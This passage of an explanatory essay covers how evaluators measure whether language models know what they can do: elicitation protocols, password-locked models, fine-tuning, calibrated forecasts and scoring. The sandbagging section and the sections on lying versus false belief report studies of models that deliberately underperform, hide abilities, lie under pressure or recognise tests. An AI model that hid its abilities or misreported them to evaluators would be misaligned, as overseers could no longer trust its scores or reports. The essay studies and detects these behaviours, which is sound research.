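METR counts false statements of inability as spurious failures, as when a model with a working browser declines a task on the grounds that language models can't use the internet. It also counts as spurious any failure caused by the model's lack of basic facts about itself or its tools, which the evaluators can supply in the prompt. On this approach, a model that fails only because it wrongly believes it can't do something still has the ability.

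Correcting a model's mistaken belief before scoring it makes sense for a safety evaluator, because an attacker could correct it too, but the resulting score can mislead an ordinary user. Under METR's rules, Gemini 3.7 Flash would probably get credit for the PointerBench score it reached after the researchers converted its scale, but a user who didn't know to convert it would get a much lower score.

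Evaluators who wanted a low score could also abuse this sorting by calling an easily fixed failure real. As safeguards, METR's rules let a third party read the records of failed runs and require the evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically. METR describes its recommendations as informed guesses, and it had not yet carried out a full evaluation by these rules when it wrote them.

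The AI Security Institute's July 2025 protocol focuses more on running elicitation as a proper experiment. Its researchers establish a baseline, choose the type of analysis and run a pilot study. They fix obvious failures, check that the model is using its tools appropriately, and try the prompting techniques that might improve its performance. They also report techniques that didn't work, so that colleagues don't repeat them. The institute says research has found gains from elicitation comparable to those from training with five to twenty times as much computing power.

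The International Network's July 2026 guidance builds on this protocol. It recommends looking closely at two to five items, using 70 to 80 per cent of the items to improve the prompts and settings, and keeping the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the final result. Evaluators shouldn't look at those last items beforehand, because they may then fit the prompt to them and overestimate what the model can do elsewhere.

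It also advises evaluators to read the records of failed runs for misread instructions, formatting errors and subtle refusals, though it acknowledges that no robust way exists to prevent unintended refusals. A partial remedy is to test a "helpful-only" model, a version without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common methods of elicitation, prompting such a model and training a model on the task. Failures can also arise because a company that hosts the model is using a compressed or wrongly configured copy, so the network advises comparing early results with the developer's published scores.

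Models sometimes fail only because the evaluators stopped too soon. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8 per cent of the tasks in a cybersecurity suite only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens, and some of those took up to 50 million. In one simulated attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI therefore treats a score that is still rising with the budget as a lower bound. Once the score levels off, the remaining failures are much less likely to be due to a shortage of tokens.

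### Models with a hidden ability

None of these procedures shows how often evaluators miss an ability. To measure that, researchers need models that fail at tasks researchers already know the models can do. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and badly when it didn't. A model's score with the password shows what it can do, so researchers can measure how much of that performance they recover without the password.

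On one account, a model exhibits a capability if it does the task well with the prompts it has been given, and possesses the capability if it would do the task well with some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the capability. Failures with the given prompts show that the model doesn't exhibit the capability, but it is much harder to show that the model doesn't possess it, because a reasonable prompt that nobody has tried might still work.

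*The Elicitation Game* (2025) used such models to compare three ways of recovering a hidden ability: prompting; activation steering, which changes some of the numbers the model computes as it runs; and fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular kind of task. It tested these methods on ordinary password-locked models and on a new kind whose hidden ability was harder to recover.

On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability in both kinds of model, but steering failed. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning recovered it in the new kind. Combining techniques seemed to help, but the paper recommends fine-tuning wherever possible.

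An evaluator who could only write prompts would therefore have judged the models' ability correctly on the multiple-choice questions but wrongly concluded that they couldn't do the programming tasks. But the researchers had built these models to resist elicitation, so the results don't show how often prompting fails to reveal an ability in ordinary models.

Fine-tuning can need very little data. Greenblatt and colleagues found that a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing programs. Multiple-choice exam questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a full solution contains much more information than a single-letter answer.

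The demonstrations have to be good, though. When a weaker model wrote them, the locked models ended up better than that model but often far worse than they were with the password. This would be a problem when evaluating a model that is better at a task than anyone who could demonstrate it. Evaluators who can check answers but can't get good demonstrations can try reinforcement learning instead. That often worked too, but only when the locked model's answers were good enough to begin with.

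### Does fine-tuning reveal an ability or teach it?

If a model succeeds after fine-tuning, it may already have had the ability, or it may have learned it from the training. The kind of training doesn't determine which. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that training on demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced by itself, while reinforcement learning may only strengthen what it could already do.

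The amount of training data is better evidence. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure of how much a model learns from its training examples that also applies to new ones. Before the model trains on example i, they record how surprising it finds the correct answer. This surprise, ℓᵢ, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that answer. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, so a probability of one half means a surprise of 1 bit and a probability of 1/256 means 8 bits. If L is the trained model's average surprise on new examples, the excess description length after n training examples is

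EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − nL.

Suppose two models each train on 100 examples. Both start with a surprise of 8 bits per example and end at 1 bit, so testing them only before and after training would show no difference. One drops to 1 bit after the first example, so its total is 8 + 99 = 107 bits and its EDL is 107 − 100 = 7 bits. The other improves steadily, so its average surprise is 4.5 bits, its total is 450 bits and its EDL is 350 bits. The first model probably only needed to find out what to do, while the second seems to have learnt how to do it.

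A single example can have this effect if it shows the model which of several familiar tasks to do. Donoway and colleagues give the question "What is 2 + 2?", which could be answered with "4" or "a simple addition problem", and one example is enough to show which is wanted. Models also learn the required format quickly, which can look like a gain in ability, so Donoway and colleagues recommend measuring surprise only on the part of the output that contains the answer. EDL also depends on the training method, so no fixed number of bits separates revealing an ability from teaching one.

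*Bits That Count* applied the measure to real models on tasks such as arithmetic and science questions. Bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a similar level, and a few bits from one example were sometimes enough to produce much of a model's best performance. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

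*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, out of billions, closed up to half of the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. A hundred parameters can't store much new knowledge, so most of that improvement must have come from what the model already had.

A small amount of data is less conclusive for a single problem, because one demonstration may contain the one idea the model lacked. Suppose a worked solution to a similar problem raises the model's success rate without Python on the invented problem from 0.30 to 0.95. The model might already have been able to use the method but not tried it, or it might have learnt the method from the demonstration.

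One way to find out is to train the model on examples that don't contain the method and see whether it still improves. Greenblatt and colleagues did something similar by training locked models on the same kind of poor answers the models already gave. Performance rose slightly on two of the four tasks. The models can't have copied better answers from these examples, so the improvement probably came from the locked ability.

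Even when fine-tuning clearly reveals an ability, the answer stays the same for a user in a chat window, who can't fine-tune the model.

### What sandbagging does to the answer key

An answer key based on measured performance is reliable only if the model did its best. Suppose a model could solve 70 of 100 questions but deliberately fails them all, and replies "no" whenever a tester asks whether it knows how to solve one. AwarenessBench compares these replies with the model's own results, so the model would score 100 per cent. If it still failed on purpose but truthfully said "yes" to the 70 questions it could solve and "no" to the rest, it would score 30 per cent, because the test would count the 70 truthful answers as overconfidence.

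Evaluators cannot correct the key without knowing what the model could have done, which may be what they are trying to find out. *Propensities Please* (2026) gives this as a reason sandbagging is harder to detect than other misbehaviour.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which one team of researchers prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform under certain conditions. Another team had to identify those two. Without training the models, the second team classified only one of the five correctly, and it suspected all three that had not been trained to underperform. When it could train the models, it got two right.

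The game's results on recovering the hidden performance were much more encouraging. Training on one correct demonstration of the task restored the full performance of both underperforming models. It sometimes improved the innocent models too, so an improvement didn't prove sandbagging. That uncertainty matters less for the answer key, because if a model does much better after one demonstration, its earlier score probably understated what it could do, whatever the reason. But the evidence comes from two models with the same origin, and Taylor and colleagues warn that a model that underperforms for reasons of its own might resist such training.

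Asking the model whether it is sandbagging doesn't help much. *Did you lie?* (2026) put eleven yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to ordinary models. Llama-3.3-70B wrongly answered that it was sandbagging on three of them and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on six, while three other models never did. So a "yes" may be a mistake, and a model that is hiding an ability has a reason to answer "no".

A very low score can reveal sandbagging. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) adapts a test that psychologists use to check whether patients are faking memory loss. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who knows nothing should get about 25 right. The probability of getting 10 or fewer right by chance is less than one in a thousand, so a person who scores that low probably recognises the right answers and avoids them.

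A model can score below chance without underperforming on purpose if it makes a systematic mistake, such as numbering the options from zero when the grader numbers them from one. A score near chance doesn't prove honesty, because the small models in the experiment didn't avoid the right answers when told to underperform.

In most tests of self-knowledge, models have no obvious reason to underperform deliberately, so a failure is more likely to come from a poor prompt or a real lack of ability than from sandbagging. Sandbagging is more plausible when a high score would have consequences for the model, as it might in a test of dangerous abilities.

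### "I can" and "I cannot" against strong elicitation

Evaluators might do all they reasonably can to bring out an ability, then compare the result with the model's prediction.

If the model said "I can" and succeeds, its statement was true under the test conditions. But this is little evidence of self-knowledge if the model says "I can" about nearly everything, which it may do, since most models are overconfident. The statement may still have been false for the person who asked, if they lacked the tools the evaluators used.

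If a model says "I can" and then fails, its claim is probably false, especially if the elicitation was thorough. Sometimes no test is necessary. A chat model without telephone access can't call the police, however well somebody prompts it. *Protective Capacity Hallucination* (2026) uses stories of people in danger to examine models' false claims that they can protect people.

If a model says "I can't" and then succeeds, its statement was false, at least under the conditions of the test. Ezra and colleagues asked models to write a multiple-choice question they would probably get wrong, and to give the correct answer. A small Llama model chose "What is the capital of France?" and explained that it might pick Berlin. It answered correctly when they asked it the question. Larger models behaved similarly.

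Ezra and colleagues see a mismatch between the models' beliefs about their limits and their actual abilities. But the request was nearly impossible to meet, since a model that can supply the right answer can usually choose it too. The models may have invented weaknesses because they were asked for them, and such answers are poor evidence of what a model would say if a user sincerely wanted to know its limits.

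In the remaining case, the model says "I can't" and fails. The simplest explanation is that it lacks the ability and has correctly said so. But it could also be sandbagging, or it could have given up because it wrongly believed that it couldn't do the task.

### Why a wrong answer need not be a lie

A model's false statement about its abilities can be an honest error, since the model may have misjudged how hard a problem was. If so, showing it its past results should help, and this does help a little. Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict their own behaviour from a description of the situation, and the predictions had a correlation of only 0.04 with the measured behaviour. When the models also saw their own earlier results, the correlation rose to 0.19. A different model that saw the same results predicted the behaviour better still, at 0.28, so the useful information came from the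 results, not from any special access the models had to themselves.

A model's beliefs about its own abilities may also be out of date. Most of its training text was written before it existed, so the descriptions of language models in that text are mostly of earlier ones. Fine-tuning can have a similar effect. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of their own behaviour, the training changed that behaviour, so the new models were partly describing the old ones. A tester can check for outdated beliefs by telling the model which model it is, what tools it has and what similar models have recently done. If a model that had said it couldn't do a task then says it can, and succeeds, the problem was probably missing information.

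Developers may train models to be modest by rewarding disclaimers and cautious replies. A model trained this way might say "I can't" out of habit, even when its other answers imply a good chance of success. A tester could instead ask for a probability, or ask how well another model with the same tools would do. Models don't seem to be modest in general, since asking about "you" raised predicted accuracy in Blandfort and Pawar's study. Modesty could still affect answers to particular kinds of request, such as medical diagnosis.

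Some answers seem wrong only because the model and the tester use "can" differently. A model with a success rate of 0.30 might say "I can't", meaning "not reliably", and then succeed on its first attempt. If the tester specifies the tools, the number of attempts and the required success rate, this kind of disagreement should disappear.

A model's false statement about its abilities could still be dishonest if the model has a reason to deceive. It might claim an ability it lacks in order to please a user, or deny one it has in order to avoid a task. An honest error shouldn't depend on such incentives, so it should stay the same when they change.

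### Telling a false belief from a lie

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) builds a test on this idea. It defines a lie as a statement that differs from what the speaker believes and that the speaker intends someone else to accept as true. For each example, the test needs the statement S, the belief B and the truth T. Comparing S with B measures honesty, and comparing B with T measures accuracy.

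To obtain S, they give the model a reason to lie, such as by asking it to write a press release for a company with something to hide. To find B, they ask about the same fact three times, neutrally. For yes-or-no facts, they add two questions about related details. Another language model extracts the position in each reply. If the neutral replies are inconsistent, the model counts as having no belief about the fact, and so can't have lied.

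Across about 1,500 examples, the ten models in the main comparison lied 27 to 63 per cent of the time. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but not more honest. Those models are old now, and *Lies We Can See* (2026) reports high honesty scores for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini.

To check the benchmark's verdicts, Ren and colleagues removed the pressure to lie after GPT-4o had answered, then asked it whether it had told the truth. Its replies agreed with the verdicts in 83.6 per cent of cases.

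These may not all have been real lies. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that a model may read some of the prompts as instructions to play a dishonest character, without meaning to mislead anybody. When asked, larger and newer models mostly described the situations as unconvincing. A high honesty score might therefore be partly due to a model recognising the test.

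The same method could be applied to capability claims. The tester would ask neutrally whether the model can solve a problem, ask again where the model has a reason to exaggerate or hide its ability, and then measure its success under strong elicitation. These are the likeliest explanations for some of the possible results, provided that the conditions stay the same throughout:

| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | Result | Likeliest explanation |
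|---|---|---|---|
| "I can" | "I can" | Failure | Honest overconfidence |
| "I can" | "I cannot" | Success | A lie that hides an ability |
| "I cannot" | "I can" | Failure | A lie that claims an ability |
| "I cannot" | "I cannot" | Success | A false belief, or a lie in both answers |

Capability claims are harder to test this way than facts about the world. The pressure itself can change the truthful answer. A model that says it can solve a problem for a quiz might reasonably say that it can't when a patient's treatment depends on the result, because "can" now requires a higher success rate. Asking for the probability of success under stated conditions would avoid this. Many models would probably also give inconsistent answers to neutral prompts about problems near the edge of their abilities. MASK would then record no belief, although the model might only be uncertain.

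Choosing examples is also difficult. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's "default belief" as what it consistently says when it has no reason to lie. It asks each question five times and discards questions where the model's answer is false. This makes sense for studying lies about facts the model knows, but in a study of capability claims it would discard all the honest errors.

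A model's choices can provide evidence that doesn't depend on what it says about itself. If a model told users that it couldn't answer certain questions, but in Ackerman's Delegate Game it regularly answered them itself instead of passing them to its teammate, and got them right, those choices would cast doubt on what it told users.

A model that consistently concealed an ability would make the same choices as one that lacked it. It would say "I can't" with and without pressure, delegate the questions and fail the tests, and MASK's method would classify it as honest. If the model showed the ability after fine-tuning on a single demonstration, that would be good evidence that "I can't" was false, but the model might have believed what it said.

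## How should the question be asked so that it has a right answer?

To judge whether a model's answer about the invented problem is right, we need to know which setting the question was about, and many questions don't specify one. Besides the yes-or-no question described earlier, Yang and colleagues asked models "How likely are you to answer the question correctly?", with a scale from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". Neither prompt specifies how much the model may reason, what tools it will have or how many attempts it gets.

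### Four ways to repair the question

The table shows four repairs applied to the invented problem. The model's success rate on this problem is 0.02 if it must answer immediately, 0.30 with written reasoning, and 0.70 with both written reasoning and Python. The last column assumes 100 attempts in each setting.

| Repair | Question | Right answer | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the conditions | With written reasoning, no tools and one attempt, would you succeed more than half the time? | No | 100 |
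| Ask for a probability | With written reasoning, no tools and one attempt, how likely are you to succeed? | 0.30 | 100 |
| Ask about several levels of effort | How likely are you to succeed at once, with written reasoning, and with Python as well? | 0.02, 0.30 and 0.70 | 300 |
| Ask for the least effort | Which is the least of these three that would let you succeed at least half the time? | Written reasoning with Python | 300 |

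Stating the conditions settles the dispute between someone thinking of a chat window and someone thinking of an agent with Python. The answer is still a yes or no that anyone can understand. But the question also has to include a required success rate, and the answer leaves out most of what the model may know about its chance of success. If the required rate is above 0.30, "no" is right whether the model's chance is 0.30 or 0.02, although a user who can easily check the result might want to try at 0.30 but not at 0.02.

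A probability needs no threshold, so people with different stakes can use the same answer. Someone who gains G from a success and loses L from a failure should go ahead if

p > L / (G + L).

If a failure does as much harm as a success does good, going ahead is worthwhile when the probability of success is above 0.5. The cut-off is 0.8 if a failure does four times as much harm as a success does good, and 0.2 if it does a quarter as much. With a forecast of 0.30, only someone whose cut-off is 0.2 should go ahead.

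A probability without conditions is as ambiguous as a "yes", and it can also be badly wrong. In 17 of Yang and colleagues' 21 combinations of model and question set, the probabilities that models stated were closer to their true success rates than the probabilities they gave to the word "Yes". Part of the difference may come from the prompts, because only the prompt asking for a stated probability told the model to reason about its uncertainty first. Even so, Qwen3-8B's stated probabilities were worse than random numbers between 0 and 1 on three of the seven sets. On one set of hard factual questions, it was right only 3 per cent of the time and its forecasts had an average squared error of 0.47. Adjusting the forecasts to fit its results on other questions cut the error to 0.03, but that improvement came from the researchers' data rather than the model's self-knowledge.

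Asking about several levels of effort tests whether the model can predict how much its chances would change with more help. The answers also tell a user what they would gain by switching on Python. But the tester has to run a set of attempts at each level, and a model can score well without judging the problem. If it forecasts 10, 40 and 80 per cent for every problem, it will usually have the order right. Asking about each level in a separate conversation makes this harder, but the model may still give a higher forecast whenever it has more help. The test should therefore include problems where more help doesn't improve results, such as the easier combinatorial problems on which DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse with Python.

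The question about least effort suits a person who is planning a job and wants the cheapest setting that is good enough. For the invented problem, the answer is written reasoning if a quarter of attempts must succeed and Python if half must. If nine in ten must succeed, none of the three settings will do, so the model has to be free to say so. Effort can also mean attempts. If a checker can recognise a correct answer, the number of attempts that gives a chance r of at least one success is the smallest whole number k for which

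k ≥ ln(1 − r) / ln(1 − p).

The model needs 114 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of at least one right answer when it must answer at once, 7 with written reasoning and 2 with Python.

This question assumes that setups can be ranked by effort, so someone has to decide whether one attempt with Python takes more or less effort than seven without it, for example by comparing their prices. It also assumes that success rises with effort, but success sometimes falls. Agents have so far been poor at forecasting their own token use, so they may not answer this question well even when it has a clear answer.

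For most purposes, it is best to state the conditions and ask for a probability. This takes no more attempts than a yes-or-no question. The tester can also convert the probability into a yes or no later, but can't recover a probability from a "no". Asking about several levels of help is worth the extra attempts when the tester wants to know whether the model understands the effect of help.

### Building one test item

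To test how well a model predicts whether it will solve the invented problem using written reasoning, a tester might ask: "You will get this problem in a new conversation. You may reason for up to 20,000 tokens, you will have no tools, and you must give one final answer. How likely is it to be correct?" The tester also records the exact model version, the hidden instructions, the temperature and the date.

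These records matter because model names are not precise enough. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) distinguishes two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol that were in use at the same time, one in ChatGPT and the other in products such as Codex, the company's programming tool. The settings behind a name can also change. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report that the company mistakenly reduced GPT-5.2's "Extended" thinking time on 10 January 2026 and restored it on 4 February. During those weeks, an answer key from December would have described a model with more thinking time than users were getting.

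The forecast and the attempts should then use the same model version and hidden instructions. The prompt for the attempts should also repeat the description of the conditions, since telling a model its token limit may change how it uses its tokens. An ordinary chat window can switch models between the forecast and the attempts without anyone noticing. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that chose between a fast model and a deeper reasoning model, based partly on the complexity of the request and on phrases such as "think hard about this". A short "can you solve this?" could have gone to the fast model and the problem itself to the reasoning model, so that one model was forecasting another's success.

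Reasoning is the only setting that may have to differ between the question and the attempts. A model that can reason before it forecasts may solve the problem first, so a tester who wants a real forecast has to turn reasoning off for the question, leave it on for the attempts, and tell the model about the difference. Each attempt should start in a new conversation, because a forecast made earlier in the same conversation can change what the model does.

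Next, the tester runs n attempts and works out how far the observed success rate might be from the true one. The usual 95 per cent margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

The margin of error is widest when the success rate p is 0.5. At that rate, 100 attempts give a margin of 10 percentage points, and narrowing it to 5 points takes 385 attempts. Yang and colleagues chose 100 to balance reliability against cost. The formula for this margin fails when p is near 0 or 1, so they also mention a better alternative, the Wilson interval. If 30 of 100 attempts succeed, the Wilson interval runs from 0.22 to 0.40. If 3 of 10 succeed, it runs from 0.11 to 0.60, so the tester can't say whether the model fails more often than it succeeds.

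A tester who wants a yes-or-no answer key also needs a threshold, and should set it before seeing the results. Otherwise, after 30 successes in 100, the tester could get a "yes" by choosing 0.25 or a "no" by choosing 0.5. The common rule of counting a problem as solved when a majority of answers are correct amounts to a threshold of 0.5, as Dragoi and colleagues note. When OpenAI released its o3-pro model in 2025, it said that it counted a problem as solved only if the model answered correctly in all four attempts. That rule is strict, but it doesn't separate success rates sharply. A model with a success rate of 0.70 would pass 24 per cent of the time, and one with 0.84 about half the time.

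### Wrong labels near the threshold

Fixing the threshold doesn't prevent mistakes if there are too few attempts. Suppose that a model "can" solve a problem if its true success rate is at least 0.5, and that the tester applies this label whenever at least half of the attempts succeed. The table shows how often the label will be wrong:

| True success rate | Right label | Wrong after 10 attempts | Wrong after 100 attempts |
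|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Cannot | 15% | under 0.1% |
| 0.40 | Cannot | 37% | 3% |
| 0.45 | Cannot | 50% | 18% |
| 0.60 | Can | 17% | 2% |
| 0.70 | Can | 5% | under 0.1% |

If a problem is labelled "can" when at least five of ten attempts succeed, a problem with a true success rate of 0.40 gets that label 37 per cent of the time. A model that estimated its success rates perfectly and answered "no" to a set of such problems would score only 63 per cent. It would score 97 per cent if the labels came from 100 attempts. But even 100 attempts often give the wrong label when the true rate is 0.45, and the number needed soon becomes impractical as the rate gets closer to the threshold.

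It is better to give close cases their own label. The tester can label a problem "cannot" if the Wilson interval for its success rate lies below 0.5, "can" if it lies above, and "too close to call" if it includes 0.5. With 100 attempts, "cannot" requires at most 40 successes and "can" requires at least 60. Any problem with a true rate below 0.5 then has less than a 3 per cent chance of being labelled "can". However, a problem with a true rate of 0.40 will be labelled "too close to call" 46 per cent of the time. With ten attempts, the same rule would leave everything from two to eight successes undecided.

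Leaving these close items out of the yes-or-no score is fair, because neither answer is clearly wrong. But the tester should report how many were left out, or readers may think the model did well on hard judgements when it faced only easy ones. The close items can stay in the test if the model states probabilities, because the items then need no yes-or-no label.

### Scoring a stated probability

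Chance errors in the measured success rate slightly raise the average Brier score of a stated probability s, and Yang and colleagues give a correction for this. If m is the measured rate in n attempts, then

corrected error = (s − m)² − m(1 − m) / (n − 1).

Suppose the model forecasts 60 per cent and succeeds in 30 of 100 attempts. The squared error is 0.090 before the correction and 0.088 after it. With a forecast of 30 per cent, the corrected error would be −0.002. Some items must have slightly negative corrected errors for the average to be right. If the model had succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, the correction would be 0.023. That is too large to ignore when comparing scores between tests, but the correction never changes which of two forecasters did better on the same items.

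An error of 0.088 means little without a comparison. Yang and colleagues use a baseline forecaster that picks a random number between 0 and 1, which has an expected error of 1/3 − p + p². For the invented problem with written reasoning, that is 0.12, so the forecast of 60 per cent beats it. But a constant forecast of 50 per cent, which requires no knowledge of the problem or the model, would have an error of only 0.04. The random baseline is therefore too easy to beat. Over a whole test, the model should have to beat a constant forecast of its own average success rate, and also other models' forecasts about it.

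### What should the question mean in ordinary use?

Most people will keep asking "can you solve this?" without stating any conditions, so a model needs a default interpretation. The question could mean whether the model can solve the problem in one attempt with the current conversation's tools and settings, or under the best known conditions.

The here-and-now reading is nearly always better for an ordinary user, because a "yes" that depends on Python is no use in a chat without it. But users now control some of the conditions. Paying ChatGPT users can set the model's effort with a slider, and someone who gets a plain "no" may give up without learning that a different setting would probably have worked. The model can keep the here-and-now reading as its default and still mention other conditions, for example by saying "I probably can't solve this here. I'd have about a 30 per cent chance,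 or 70 per cent with Python."

The here-and-now reading works for a researcher if the attempts take place in the same setting as the question. The researcher should still specify that reading, because the model might interpret the question differently. A safety evaluator wants to know whether the model can succeed under the best known conditions, but evaluators know how to ask for that, and a default should suit people who haven't thought about conditions.

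"Can you solve this?" is often a request, like "can you pass the salt?", rather than a question about ability. If the problem is short, the most useful reply is an attempted solution with the model's confidence in it. This also avoids relying on a forecast of success, which in mathematics can be much less accurate than a judgement of a finished answer. A forecast is worth having first if the attempt would take hours, cost a lot or change the user's files.

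### What developers tell their models

Parts of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, support the here-and-now reading. It asks Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, and never to create a false impression of itself, even with technically true statements. If a model can solve a problem only with Python, answering "yes" to a user who has no Python would create a false impression. The document also allows Claude to answer within a framework that is clear from context, such as explaining what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works. By the same reasoning, a model in a chat can answer for that chat without listing every other setting.

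If a request is genuinely ambiguous, Claude should ask what the user means. Anthropic objects to deliberately vague answers meant to avoid controversy or placate people, and a bare "it depends" can come close to that. Claude may decline a task without giving reasons, but it should make clear that it isn't helping, and it shouldn't do worse work while implying that this is its best. If Claude said "can't" when it meant "won't", it would go against this guidance, and the answer would count as a false "no" in a test of self-knowledge.

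OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. According to its release notes, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August 2026. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, lists guidelines on expressing uncertainty, stating assumptions, and asking clarifying questions when appropriate. For the invented problem, stating an assumption ("without Python, probably not") is usually better than asking, because the user can correct a wrong guess with one more message. Asking makes more sense when a misunderstanding would do damage. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files.

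These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, which may differ from how the models actually behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents the spec as a target, not as a claim that its models already meet it. Researchers have measured overconfidence in both companies' models, which shows how far the models can fall short of conveying the right amount of confidence.

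### Objections to stating the conditions

A question only has to state the conditions that would change its answer. This answers the objection that the list of conditions never ends, since besides reasoning and tools it could include the exact wording of the prompt, the temperature, the load on the server and the chips that run the model. Harding and Sharadin observe that people don't usually make claims about what a model can do on particular chips. In less obvious cases, a tester can vary one condition on a sample of problems and see whether the results change. When Yang and colleagues lowered the temperature, each model's success rates on trivia questions stayed in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.92 and 0.97, and their ranking of forecasting methods hardly changed. For questions like these, the tester can record the temperature without stating it in the prompt.

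The tester can't control some conditions, such as server load, but can spread the attempts over several days so that the measured rate is an average over the load in that period. A condition that nobody thought of may still matter, as the scale of the coordinates did on PointerBench. Once somebody finds one, the tester can add it to the question and measure again.

A model may also lack information about its own settings, because its input need not include its effort level or token limit. The model can change partway through a conversation, too. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued on newer models. If a user had received a "yes" from GPT-5.1 before the switch and sent the problem afterwards, a different model would have attempted it.

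Testers can solve this by putting the settings in the question. If they leave them out, a bad forecast may come from a wrong guess about the settings, and they can't distinguish that from poor self-knowledge. Guessing the settings from clues is a separate skill, which testers can measure by asking the model what tools and budget it has. One such clue, according to Anthropic's document, is a conversation with no instructions from a business, which probably means a developer is testing Claude. In ordinary use, the company running the chat could include the settings in its hidden instructions. Until it does, the model can say what settings it is assuming.

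A more serious objection from safety evaluators is that an answer about stated conditions can hide what a model can do at its best. A model that says "not without tools" may be right but leave out that it would probably succeed with Python. The evaluator therefore has to ask a further question, such as which prompt, tools and budget would help most, and how likely the model would be to succeed with them. The reply may suggest something to try, but it can't serve as an upper limit on the model's ability, because the model may be mistaken or sandbagging.

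Evaluators may also need a much lower threshold. Harding and Sharadin note that for some harmful capabilities, such as producing hate speech, it may be worrying if a model succeeds in any situation. If the invented problem were a step in a cyberattack, even the 0.02 rate would matter, because an attacker who could make 100 attempts and see which one worked would probably succeed. Since somebody may later find a better prompt or tool, an evaluator who records a "no" should also record the date and the test conditions.
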